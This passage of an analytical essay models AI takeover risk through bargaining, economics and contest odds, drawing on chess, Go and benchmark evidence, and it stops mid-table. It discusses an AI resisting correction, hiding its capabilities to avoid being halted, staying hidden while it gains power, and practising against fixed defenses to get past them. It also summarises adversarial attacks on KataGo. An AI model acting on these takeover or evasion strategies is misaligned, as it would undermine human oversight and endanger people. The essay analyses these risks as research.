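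Mohseni's parameter sweep included a version in which the value of the AI's goal doesn't grow with capability. In that version, no combination of parameters required alignment of 0.9 or more. For highly independent AIs with strong bargaining positions, the median requirement was 0.51, compared with 0.98 when the goal's value did grow. An alignment of 0.51 is still substantial, but achieving it would be a very different engineering problem from achieving 0.98.

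Technology can also keep the requirement down by reducing what people need. If human productivity rises in proportion to capability, from 10 when κ is 10 to 100 when κ is 100, the lower bound stays at 0.61. Mohseni accepts this but doubts it can continue forever, because people need a minimum amount of land, food and energy.

### Four ways to live with a thief

Thompson starts with an AI that wants paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. To make them it needs zinc that people own, which it can buy or steal. People are progressively weaker across the four cases, and human governments can punish the AI only in the first.

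In that case, the AI buys the zinc if it expects punishment for stealing. People will punish a theft only when tolerating it would be worse for them than punishing it, so the AI can get away with small thefts, much as shoplifters do. Thompson says the threat of punishment may be enough to make a "moderately powerful" AI cooperate.

In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. The local AI may then take a little of the zinc each year instead of taking it all and driving people away.

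In the third case, a single AI dominates and people have nowhere else to go. The AI can take everything they have, but then they have little reason to produce more zinc next year. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a secure autocrat has an interest in the prosperity of the people it taxes. The AI therefore taxes people and lets them keep enough to continue working.

The arithmetic is the same for skimming and taxing. Let *S* be what the AI gets in the year it steals everything, *T* what it can take every year while people stay and work, and *s* what it gets each year after a theft. If the AI values next year's zinc at a fraction *d* of this year's, it holds back when

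*d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With *S* at 10, *T* at 6 and *s* at 2, the AI holds back if *d* is at least 0.5. A digital mind with no natural lifespan would probably be more patient than that. Thompson warns that short-sighted AIs, which some researchers hope would be less inclined to seek power, could be worse for people because they would take everything immediately.

In the fourth case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. Thompson draws on Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only enough to live on, so there is nothing worth stealing, and the AI has to pay in advance if it wants more. It will do so if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. If the zinc is worth 5 to it on arrival and ignoring people is worth 4, it must value later delivery at least 80% as much as immediate delivery. Otherwise, it leaves people to live at subsistence.

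Trading on credit would be hard for people to do. Thompson treats humanity as a single player that can decide to stop producing, but billions of people would each have to give up the benefits of a surplus, and anyone who kept a large stockpile would still be worth robbing.

Thompson also uses a modest standard for avoiding catastrophe. He considers an AI that enslaves people and concludes that it would have reason to feed them, give them medical care and educate them if that raised their output. Mohseni asks whether people would be at least as well off as before AI, and an efficiently run slave economy plainly fails that standard.

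### What the AI gets after the theft

The models also differ in a factual assumption. Thompson assumes that *s* is smaller than *T*, meaning that the AI gets less in the long run if it ruins people than if it taxes them. The conclusion depends on this assumption. If the AI could get 5 a year after taking everything, perhaps by running the mines with its own machines, it would need a *d* of at least 0.8 to hold back. If it could get 6, the same as from taxing people, it would not hold back however patient it was.

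A fully independent AI in Mohseni's model loses nothing when people stop working, and it gains the resources they were using. The disagreement is therefore about whether human output stays valuable to an AI that could use people's land and energy itself. Patience can even be bad for people, because a patient AI might spend decades building replacements for human workers. Thompson's fixed payoffs leave out this option.

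The threat to withhold production has the same weakness. If people stop mining zinc, an AI can't steal the metal they would have produced, but stopping work doesn't remove the ore in the ground or the sunlight that falls on the fields.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that is self-sufficient and indifferent to what people own, and suggests that people might bribe it to limit harms such as pollution. It is unclear what they could offer, since an AI that accepts a bribe must want something people can supply, and so is not fully self-sufficient.

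### Comparative advantage and its exception

Thompson expects human output to stay valuable because of comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by trading with someone who is worse than you at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith gives the fullest popular defense of this idea in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Suppose an AI can use a given amount of computing to produce either $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 by seeing the patient for an hour. Moving the computing from engineering to medicine would gain $800 in medicine and lose $2,000 in engineering, so the human should see the patient even though the AI is five times better at it.

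Making computing cheaper doesn't refute this. Smith argues that a richer world would have more valuable uses for AI, so diverting it to ordinary jobs would mean giving up more. As long as something limits computing without also limiting people, some work will be better left to people.

But people and AI both need energy. Suppose the energy and land that support the doctor could instead run another unit of computing. Replacing the doctor would then lose $200 and gain $2,000. Smith accepts this exception, and says that if making more computing took only energy, it could make economic sense to starve people to make more AI. Something similar happened to horses, which never lost their comparative advantage in pulling things, but the land and human effort they required became more profitable elsewhere.

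The 2026 introduction to Smith's essay treats this competition for land and energy, more than job loss, as the main danger, and recommends legal limits on what data centers can use. Smith thinks most governments would step in before people starved. He also doubts that energy is the only bottleneck, since the cost of a chip factory has historically doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little.

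Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* makes a related argument that computing will stay scarce, because shrinking transistor gates from their current size to one atom wide would increase density only about 140-fold. That figure is a ratio of lengths, so the gain in transistors per area could be much larger. Even with a limit on density, more chips could be made to increase total computing power.

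The LessWrong post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, to show that comparative advantage doesn't rule out taking people's resources instead of trading with them. When Europeans reached the Americas, they could have traded peacefully with the inhabitants, but the inhabitants' labor wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* applies the same argument to AI. If AI can do everything more cheaply than people, counting the resources that keep people alive, then using those resources for AI would be more profitable.

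Comparative advantage implies that people always add something, so independence (θ) is below 1. But under Mohseni's condition, people stay as well off as before only if what they add is worth more than the share they need, which means 1 − θ must exceed x_h. In the earlier example, they would have to account for more than a tenth of the AI's productivity.

### Wages and leverage

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens to that contribution when AI can do all economically valuable work and computing grows without limit. Restrepo compares AI to a country so large that it makes both goods itself and sets their relative price, rather than specializing as two trading countries do in textbooks. If only people did some essential task, that task would hold back growth in everything else, so the economy would eventually use computing for it too. Only work that isn't essential for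 growth, such as some arts, crafts or hospitality, might remain exclusively human.

People would still earn wages, because their work would save computing that has other uses. But their wages could never exceed the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. As computing expanded, wages would level off while output kept growing, and labor's share of income would fall towards zero.

In Restrepo's long-run economy, the contribution of people who compete with AI is added to that of computing, so if they all stopped working, output would fall by exactly the share they had been earning. If they earned 2% of income, an AI running the economy would lose 2% of its output without them, much less than the 10% they need in the example. Today the loss would be far greater than labor's share of income, because so much else depends on human work. Restrepo's title refers to this contrast between today's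 economy, which would collapse if half of us stopped working, and the later one, where nobody would notice.

High wages are therefore poor evidence that people have leverage. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AI if computing and human skill were the only scarce resources, because people could otherwise run the old economy on their own. That argument fails if the separate economy also needs land and energy, because it would have to compete with AI for them. Restrepo adds that people also own the land and would profit from higher rents, but that holds only if someone still enforces their ownership.

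Employment is also a poor measure. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) simulates firms and finds that all fourteen human workers keep their jobs when AI of fairly modest ability enters the market, but specialists' wages fall by about 30% and coordinators' by about 46%. A moderately superhuman AI could therefore leave everyone employed and still weaken their position considerably.

Some workers could do better during the transition than after it. According to Restrepo, people with an essential skill that AI hasn't yet learned can earn large premiums until it learns the last of their tasks. If AI's capabilities are uneven, a few occupations would probably have this temporary leverage and the rest would have very little.

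### Would an AI that doesn't need people leave them alone?

People might survive becoming economically irrelevant. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argues that as people's influence declines, AI can harm them more easily but has less reason to. City dwellers have no reason to fight hunter-gatherers, who hardly ever interfere with anyone's plans in a modern city, but they would have one if hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments.

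Barnett argues that in the short run people still control most of the physical world, so an AI that attacked them would face severe retaliation and would probably do better by trading. The period between the short run and the long run could be more difficult, because people would be too weak to deter an attack but still strong enough to interfere.

Barnett raises a better objection to his own analogy. People kill wild animals all the time by clearing forests and building roads, even though they have no quarrel with them. He thinks people would fare better than wild animals because they can negotiate agreements, because AIs might protect weaker agents in case they are later outclassed themselves, and because people could use technology to improve their own abilities.

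The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputes this in the comments on Barnett's post. He argues that most people don't even consider murder or fraud because they care about fitting in with their culture, and that an AI might lack that motive. It would then follow norms only as long as someone could enforce them. Byrnes also doubts that being able to negotiate would save people who have less and less to offer. Eventually the best deal they could get might be a painless death in exchange for not resisting.

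Mohseni agrees with Barnett that an AI that can get everything it wants without touching what people have would leave them no worse off. But an AI that outbids people for land, energy and materials makes them poorer without attacking anyone. Noahpinion gives historical examples of something like this, including the cultivation of cash crops in India, which is thought to have worsened a famine there in the late 1800s.

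Besides food and housing, people may value the ability to correct the AI. Even an AI with a bounded goal would then have a reason to resist, because correction could stop it from reaching that goal. Mohseni shows that some alignment is necessary in this case, however modest the goal. Better oversight increases the amount of alignment needed, because the likelier correction is, the more it threatens the AI's goal.

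Yudkowsky's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* argues that an AI wouldn't necessarily spare Earth's sunlight just because it is only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of $170 billion, and points out that Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks.

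Whether that small fraction helps depends on the AI's goal. An AI that values every joule equally would lose just as much by sparing Earth's sunlight, even if it had the rest of the solar system. An AI with a bounded goal would gain almost nothing from the last few parts in ten billion, so a trace of concern for people or a slight risk of retaliation would be enough to make it spare them. Whatever its goal, a moderately superhuman AI couldn't capture the Sun's output. It would compete for the electricity and land that people use now, which are a much larger fraction of what it could get.

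### How dependent is AI today?

Nobody seems to have a good estimate of θ. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of AI's labor, chips and power still requires people, partly because a rule that halts AI based only on its capability would give the AI a reason to hide it. The paper offers no measurements of its own.

AI still depends on people to mine materials, run chip factories, build data centers and maintain the power grid. AI cannot yet do all human work, and robots cannot run the computing supply chain without people. If human labor stopped tomorrow, most AI systems would probably stop soon afterwards. In the model's terms, independence is close to zero for an AI that has to plan on surviving for years.

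Computing also looks scarce compared with human brains. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second at their peak, and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. Taken literally, all the world's computers together match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains, while there are about eight billion people. Computing capacity has grown since that estimate was made in 2023. The comparison is also crude, because a computer may need far more or far less computing than a brain to do the same job.

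Evidence about the labor market is harder to interpret. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies work that people still do for AI systems, including checking their output and deciding what they should aim for. This work relies more on accumulated experience than on formal education, and the paper calls the human advantage "strictly provisional." Current models cheat, so companies have a good reason to pay for such checks. But a misaligned AI pursuing its own ends doesn't need anyone to verify that it did what its developers wanted. Some of the most secure human jobs might therefore give people no leverage over the AI they most need to restrain.

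Physical dependence is more useful, though some forms of it take effect faster than others. Cutting the power can stop a data center almost at once, but stopping chip production leaves existing chips running, perhaps for years, and an AI might use that time to find another supplier.

An AI that depends heavily on people may not depend on anyone in particular. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they will undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. An AI with money could hire technicians much as companies do, and any technician who refused would lose the job to another. To have leverage, a group must control something the AI can't get elsewhere, as a coalition of suppliers or the owners of a critical part of the chip supply chain would.

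Those owners might not share the benefits. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls what the AI needs and has a stronger bargaining position than everyone else. Even with no alignment, this group stays above its old standard of living until the AI is 92% independent. The other 95% need an alignment of 0.81 to stay above theirs when the AI is half independent.

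## How much does a modest advantage raise the chance of winning?

An AI that was sure to win a fight would have little reason to pay people for anything it could take. Cohen's sixth assumption, that an advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one whenever winning is possible, is close to an assumption of certain victory. It doesn't apply to tic-tac-toe against a careful opponent, because no agent can win that game, however intelligent it is. In most conflicts either side could win, so it matters how far a given advantage shifts the odds.

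### Ratings and single games

Chess players use the Elo system, which gives each player a rating and predicts results from the gap between ratings. A player who is *D* points ahead has an expected score per game of

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If there are no draws, this is simply the chance of winning. It comes to 64% at a gap of 100 points, 76% at 200 and 91% at 400.

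If there are no draws, a player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent loses more than a third of their games. Longer matches help the favorite. The same player wins a best-of-21 match about 91% of the time, which is about how often a 400-point favorite wins a single game. An AI with a modest advantage would likewise have a much better chance in a long match, but it might not get to choose the length.

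### When one side has more

Chess players start with equal armies. People would start a conflict with AI holding nearly all the land, factories, weapons and legal authority, so a useful model has to include resources as well as skill. Economists use contest success functions for this, in settings that range from lobbying to war. In a common version, side A wins with probability

*P* = (*eR*)^*m* / ((*eR*)^*m* + 1).

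Here *e* is A's effectiveness per unit of resources compared with its opponent's, and *R* is A's resources as a fraction of the opponent's. The exponent *m* is how decisive the contest is, meaning how reliably the stronger side wins.

Suppose an AI is twice as effective per unit but has a tenth of the resources. Its relative strength is 2 × 0.1, or 0.2. It wins 17% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, but only 0.8% of the time at a decisiveness of 3. These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has an accepted way to measure effectiveness or decisiveness for a conflict between people and AI.

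High decisiveness is bad for this AI because the AI is the weaker side overall. If it were 20 times as effective, its relative strength would be 2, and raising the decisiveness from 1 to 3 would increase its chance of winning from 67% to 89%.

The Elo formula is a special case of this one, in which the decisiveness is 1 and a tenfold difference in strength is worth 400 points. On that scale, being twice as effective is worth about 120 points, and having a tenth of the resources puts a side 400 points behind. A 120-point advantage would look impressive between two chess players, but a side that is twice as effective with a tenth of the resources is still about 280 points behind.

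### Many small rounds

The contest function describes a single fight. A small edge can raise the chance of winning much more when the conflict consists of many small fights, as in the gambler's ruin problem.

Suppose people and an AI hold 100 units of resources between them, and the AI starts with 10. Each round transfers one unit from the loser to the winner, and the AI wins 52% of the rounds. They play until one side has everything. If *r* is the AI's chance of losing a round divided by its chance of winning it (0.48 / 0.52), the chance that the AI ends up with everything is

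(1 − *r*^10) / (1 − *r*^100),

or about 55%. A 52% edge corresponds to 14 Elo points, which nobody would notice over a few games. Without the edge, the AI's chance would be 10%, the same as its share of the resources.

The AI's main danger is an early run of bad luck. If it reaches 50 units, its chance of losing is below 2%. The contest lasts about 1,100 rounds on average.

The result is fragile, though. The table changes one feature of the example at a time, again with invented numbers.

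| Version of the contest | Chance that the AI takes everything |
|---|---|
| 52% edge, one unit per round | 55% |
| 55% edge | 87% |
| Ten units per round | 14% |
| People eliminate the edge once the AI holds 20 units | 14% |
| 0.1% chance each round that the AI loses everything | 12% |
| 1% chance each round that the AI loses everything | 0.006% |

### Which model fits a real conflict?

Lawsuits, break-ins to company networks and competition for customers come in thousands of small rounds, so a slight edge could eventually shift much wealth and influence to AI without any single event that looked like a defeat for people. A coup or an open war has few rounds and enormous stakes, which gives the side with more resources a much better chance of surviving its opponent's superior skill. Raising the stake to ten units makes the example more like a coup or a war.

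The chance of winning also depends on whether the loser of a round can try again. The last two rows of the table probably better describe an AI that has to stay hidden, since people who catch it may shut it down and take back everything it has gained. Even a one-in-a-thousand risk per round removes most of its chance of winning, because it has to take that risk so many times. An AI with copies on many computers is in a better position if losing one copy sets it back only one unit.

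People can usually recover from a failed company or a hacked hospital, but not from extinction. If one successful attack by an AI could kill everyone, and the AI can survive failed attacks and try again, the conflict is dangerous even when each attack has only a small chance of success.

Finally, both sides can learn. If people study each defeat and close the gap by the time the AI has doubled its holdings, the AI's chance of taking everything falls to about 14%. If the AI learns faster than people, its advantage would grow instead. The second row of the table shows how much difference three more percentage points can make.

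### Chess without a knight or a queen

Chess programs offer a direct test of how much skill can make up for fewer resources. Leela Chess Zero is a program that its developers have adapted to play "odds" games, which it starts without one or more of its pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an unofficial 18-game match in which the program played without one of its knights against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Each player had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move. Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2.

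That is a score of 83%. By the Elo formula, Leela played about 280 points better than Lenderman even after giving up the knight, although 18 games allow only a rough estimate.

A larger handicap didn't always offset Leela's advantage either. In one blitz challenge, Leela played without its queen while its opponents played without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that at the start of a game a queen is worth about eight pawns and a knight about three, so Leela began roughly five pawns behind, more than the value of a rook by the same estimates. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several international masters and a grandmaster tried the challenge on the first day. Each player initially had three minutes for the whole game. After 300 games Leela's score was over 86%, and the organizer let players have an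 extra second per move.

Leela's results in odds games are strong evidence that grandmasters are not near the limit of chess skill. However, these results depend on a kind of skill that ordinary chess programs don't need. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in odds games the best moves matter much less than creating and maintaining tension, and that the program often has to accept an even worse position to get chances to win. This would be hopeless against a perfect opponent, but it works against people because they make mistakes in complicated positions.

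Leela learned to set those problems through specialized training, and its developers could play as many games as they liked without losing anything important. An AI in conflict with humanity would have no comparable practice wars to learn from, so it would have to guess which situations make governments or armies blunder. Its opponents would also have their own AI tools, unlike the masters in these games.

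### Two extra stones in Go

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won a three-game match against KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, with a two-stone handicap. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and compete to surround territory. Lantz explains in *Go Lives* that the handicap let Shin place two stones before KataGo's first move. KataGo also received only half a point for moving second, instead of the roughly 7.5 points that players now consider fair.

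*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026) puts the value of the handicap at about 17 points. Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (Guancha, 2026) reports that he won the third by 11.5 points and puts his chance of winning at the start of that game at 99%. Such estimates normally assume that both sides will play as well as the program does. Shin lost one of the three games from much the same starting position, which gives some idea of how much KataGo's skill helped it, though three games are too few to measure this precisely.

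Shin's method fits the models above, which imply that a player who is ahead in resources but behind in skill should want as few rounds as possible. In the second game, he chose a long, well-studied opening sequence that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. In the third, he avoided fights and protected his territory.

The terms of the match also limited KataGo's thinking. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating during Shin's turns. According to KataGo's training website, each doubling of speed may be worth 150 to 250 Elo points, which means the faster copy would beat the slower one 70% to 81% of the time. That estimate comes from games between versions of KataGo and may not carry over to games against people. Still, an AI can turn extra computing into skill much more easily than a person can.

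The result may not last. Eight days after the final game, KataGo's developers released their first official version that supports transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, and described the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all the earlier ones. Before Shin's victory, KataGo had overwhelmed professionals at two stones, according to a South Korean newspaper cited by Guancha. The match shows that a lead in resources can be enough to beat a superhuman opponent, though this lead was barely large enough.

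### Beating a better player by playing badly

People beat KataGo without a handicap years before Shin did, using a flaw that another AI had found. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* wrongly describes Shin as the first human to defeat it.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side's moves. It could see how KataGo's neural network would respond in any position, but not the network's internal workings.

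The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. It won almost every game against a version of KataGo that chose its moves without looking ahead. The researchers then blocked the trick with a rule about when KataGo could pass, and repeated the attacker's training.

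The second attacker found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo failed to detect the threat in time. Training this attacker took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, yet it won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. It still won 72% when KataGo considered ten million positions before each move. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

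The attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats those amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can describe this, because Elo places all players on a single scale of skill. A 97% score against KataGo would put the attacker about 600 points above KataGo, and so even further above the amateurs who beat it.

Any human player can learn to avoid the trap, so it seems that a superhuman program should be able to as well. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first, already used by KataGo's developer, was to add examples of the trap to the program's training. The second was more intensive, with nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the defender learned to resist it. The third was a new Go program they built around a transformer, in case the older type of network was to blame. They then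 trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Defended program | Attacker's win rate | Positions the defender considered per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024, after further training on new attacks | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense, against the final attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| The same program, against a separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
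| Transformer program | 78% | 65,536 |

KataGo is superhuman when it searches only about 64 positions per move, and all of these programs except the transformer searched far more than that. The transformer was weaker, and roughly matched top professionals at half the search listed in the table. All the attackers in the table used some version of the ring.

More search helped the defender in several cases. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo considered 65,536 positions. The attacker with an 81% win rate won only 4% of games when its opponent considered 4,096 positions instead of 512. The defenses made the programs harder to beat but didn't remove the weakness. KataGo's own switch to transformers is unlikely to remove it by itself, since the transformer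 in this experiment was also vulnerable to the ring.

In these experiments, a much weaker player can win reliably if it has the right strategy, and a player that is far stronger in ordinary play may not find and fix the weakness that strategy exploits. This is the clearest evidence against the view that the more capable side wins whenever winning is possible.

People couldn't count on such a trick in a conflict, however. The attackers could practice against an opponent that stayed the same. Developers can do this with their own AI, and would do well to do it before a conflict starts, but an AI that kept learning could change in the meantime. A trick that people have used once also may not work again. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop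 them.

An AI could use the same method against people. With enough practice against a particular defense, it can get past that defense even if it isn't better than people in general. Much of the software that people rely on is easy to copy and practice on.

### Intelligence and other advantages

Grace doubts that intelligence beats other advantages as reliably as the standard argument for catastrophe assumes. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty all help people gain power, and an AI might start with little of any of them. Grace distinguishes the claim that whoever has more control now will tend to gain an even larger share from the claim that whoever is more intelligent will gain a larger share even from a worse starting position. The second claim is roughly correct in the gambler's ruin but fails under the contest function.

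As evidence, Grace points out that people with an IQ of 130 apparently earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are apparently only somewhat more intelligent than other people. These comparisons might show little about AI if all humans were very similar in ability, but Grace argues that the human range is often large. In chess, about 2,000 Elo points separate the best players from the worst, while guesses about the gap between amateurs and random play run from 400 to 2,800.

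The earnings figures are weak evidence about conflict, because many intelligent people don't try to get rich, and those who do have to follow laws that stop them from taking what others own. The figures do show that intelligence produces only modest gains when an individual works within institutions that other people run, and a moderately superhuman AI would probably start in that position.

Grace's stronger argument, which also underlies the Manhattan Project example, is that human power comes from knowledge and organization that billions of people built up. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an ordinary person in modern America can use what others have built to order drinks from across the ocean. Even a much more intelligent individual would add little to that accumulated knowledge and organization.

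Grace mentions two limits to this argument. AI systems may be better than people at absorbing existing knowledge and coordinating with one another, so they might benefit more from what society has built. Some tasks also depend on the best individual rather than on combined effort. If no individual human can solve a certain mathematical problem, humanity can't either, and an AI slightly better than the best mathematician would be ahead of everyone. The AI could win a conflict that depended on one such discovery, despite its small advantage.

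### How much room is there above human skill?

An AI can be vastly better than people at a task only if the task leaves room for vastly better performance, which Grace calls "headroom." Tic-tac-toe has none for a competent player, and a fork is already about as useful as a fork can be. Weather forecasting has little headroom because tiny measurement errors grow so quickly that even a perfect reasoner probably couldn't forecast much further ahead than people can.

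Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall. Contests are among the tasks where Grace expects the most, because as one side improves, the other still benefits from being slightly better. This is a significant concession for an argument about conflict, but Grace adds that if both sides improve, the balance between them might end up unchanged, as when brilliant AI prosecutors face brilliant AI defense lawyers.

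A common reply to Grace's doubts is that the real world leaves far more room for skill than any board game. Extra skill soon stops helping in tic-tac-toe, which has very few possible positions, but it matters much more in chess, which has many more. The world has vastly more possible actions than chess, and people often see afterwards that they chose badly. On this view, humans are still beginners at acting in the real world, and even a slightly more skilled agent might find winning strategies that nobody has thought of.

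The chess results give this reply some support. Leela's victories without a knight show that grandmasters still make many mistakes when a program steers them into positions they find difficult, even though strong players draw so many games from the normal starting position that their play can seem nearly perfect. Generals and ministers very likely make more mistakes than grandmasters do.

But a larger space of actions doesn't necessarily give the more intelligent side a larger advantage. Leela has complete information about the board and the effect of every move. In a real conflict, success could depend on whether an officer obeys an order or a power line fails in a storm, and better reasoning can't make up for information the AI doesn't have. Intelligence would then improve the AI's results on average over many attempts, but the AI may not get many. People can also use the larger space of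 actions, which probably contains more traps like the ring of stones, including some that an AI would miss.

There is therefore probably a lot of room above human skill, but it is much less clear how much of it an AI could use at its first attempt. Grace notes that the outcome would also depend on how much thinking AI systems did in total, and that systems as capable as a million human civilizations probably could take over the world. Extra copies add to an AI's resources without making it more intelligent, and in the contest function they count just as much as greater intelligence would. An AI that is twice as effective as people has even odds with half their resources, however decisive the contest is.

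## Do uneven abilities make catastrophe less likely?

The contest function reduces all of an AI's strengths and weaknesses to one number, its effectiveness, which is a big simplification for current systems. In tests from autumn 2026, one OpenAI model solved almost every research calculation it was given in theoretical physics but failed most attempts at a complete physics project. A plan to take over the world would probably require both kinds of work and many others. Some other catastrophes would require much less, so an AI whose weaknesses rule out a takeover might still be able to cause one of those.

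### Strengths and weaknesses in late 2026

AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do comparable work in theoretical physics, using 50 unpublished problems. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighboring fields much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 with access to the web, at an average cost of under $3. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the errors were in the experts' solutions.

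Hacking is another strength. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of the ability to exploit software flaws, into one index. On that index, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Mythos was also the first model to complete the whole attack on one simulated network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

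Long, open-ended work is much harder for these systems. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 tasks based on projects that physicists had completed themselves, in about 270 days on average. The agent gets a short brief, like one a supervisor might write, and has ten hours to read the literature, choose a method, do the research and write a paper. It passes if its numbers are right and the paper meets every requirement the physicist considers essential. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 27.4% of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed 23.2%.

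Physicists who reviewed GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts seldom blamed a lack of physics knowledge. They found loose reasoning in 48% of the failures, such as checking a result with a method that relied on the same mistaken assumption. In 34%, the agent lacked an expert's sense of what was important. For example, it might keep adjusting the wrong part of a broken program.

Current models also make mistakes on tasks that seem trivial. A typical question in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam's 544 questions come in sets of four similar versions. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to get all four versions right four times each (16 correct answers in a row). About 73% of wrong answers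 came from misreading an image, and thinking for longer did little to fix that. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, its score on the stricter measure rose by 42 points in mathematics and algorithms but by only 3 in vision.

This test probably understates how well models perform relative to people. It includes only questions that some earlier model got wrong and at least three of four people got right. Even so, individual people answered only 90.8% of the final questions correctly. Someone with that accuracy, making independent errors, would get four questions right in a row about 68% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra got 16 right in a row 92.4% of the time, so the best model may already be more consistent than the people it was compared with.

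"Vision" is itself too broad a category. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), models' accuracy at counting ranges from 4.6% to 27.5%. *GestaltBench* (2026) covers twelve kinds of task that involve combining visual details into a whole. People averaged at least 37% on every kind, while each model scored below 10% on at least half of them. But the best model beat people on one kind, by 88% to 71%. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra also beat people at judging which objects are within a certain distance, by 85.6% to 71.3%.

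### Why abilities develop unevenly

One explanation is that training improves whatever the training objective rewards and neglects the rest. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, turn this into a mathematical theory. Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps, each of which follows the gradient *g*, the direction in which the model's error changes fastest. Let *C*ᵢ measure the model's skill at ability *i*. The share of a step that goes to that ability is

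*E*ᵢ = |⟨∇*C*ᵢ, *g*⟩| / Σⱼ |⟨∇*C*ⱼ, *g*⟩|.

The angle brackets measure how much a step that reduces the error also changes the ability. The shares add up to 1. If most of the training goes to a few abilities, those improve much more than the others. Shu and Wei measure jaggedness by the variance of the improvements.

Suppose the training objective mostly rewards predicting the next few words and gives long-term coherence a small weight ε. An ability that helps only with long-term coherence then improves at a rate proportional to ε. A larger model trained the same way should be better at most things but still uneven. Adding an objective that directly rewards the neglected ability should improve it, as should training on a related ability that uses the same internal machinery.

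The theory is less informative than it looks. Its shares must add up to 1, so giving one ability a larger share always leaves less for the others, even if a single training step improves all of them. The main result also assumes that abilities are about equally easy to train. If one ability takes twice as much training as another, an uneven split could bring both to the same level. The paper's predictions still need testing.

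It does offer a plausible explanation for the gap in physics. Developers can easily reward a correct calculation, but they have trouble scoring a decision to drop one question for a better one. Chandra and colleagues point out that calculations with checkable answers come late in research, after somebody has built a theory and found a good question about it. In their experience, agents are bad at changing direction when a problem proves too hard, and they suggest new problems that dwell on details people find uninteresting.

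AI abilities look uneven partly because we compare them with human abilities, which are uneven in different ways. Across 19 kinds of question, Kelly and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between people's accuracy and that of models. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. An AI that tried to take over might therefore choose a plan that avoids its weaknesses and looks nothing like one people would make.

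### Needing every ability or only one

Suppose a takeover requires six abilities, and an AI has a 95% chance of success with each of five and a 30% chance with the sixth. If these chances are independent, its chance of succeeding at all six is 0.95⁵ × 0.3, or about 23%. If they aren't, it could be anywhere from 5% to 30%. For a catastrophe that requires only one of its strong abilities, the AI has a 95% chance of success.

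The table compares this AI with others, again using invented numbers.

| Chance of success with each ability | All six needed | Only the best one needed |
|---|---|---|
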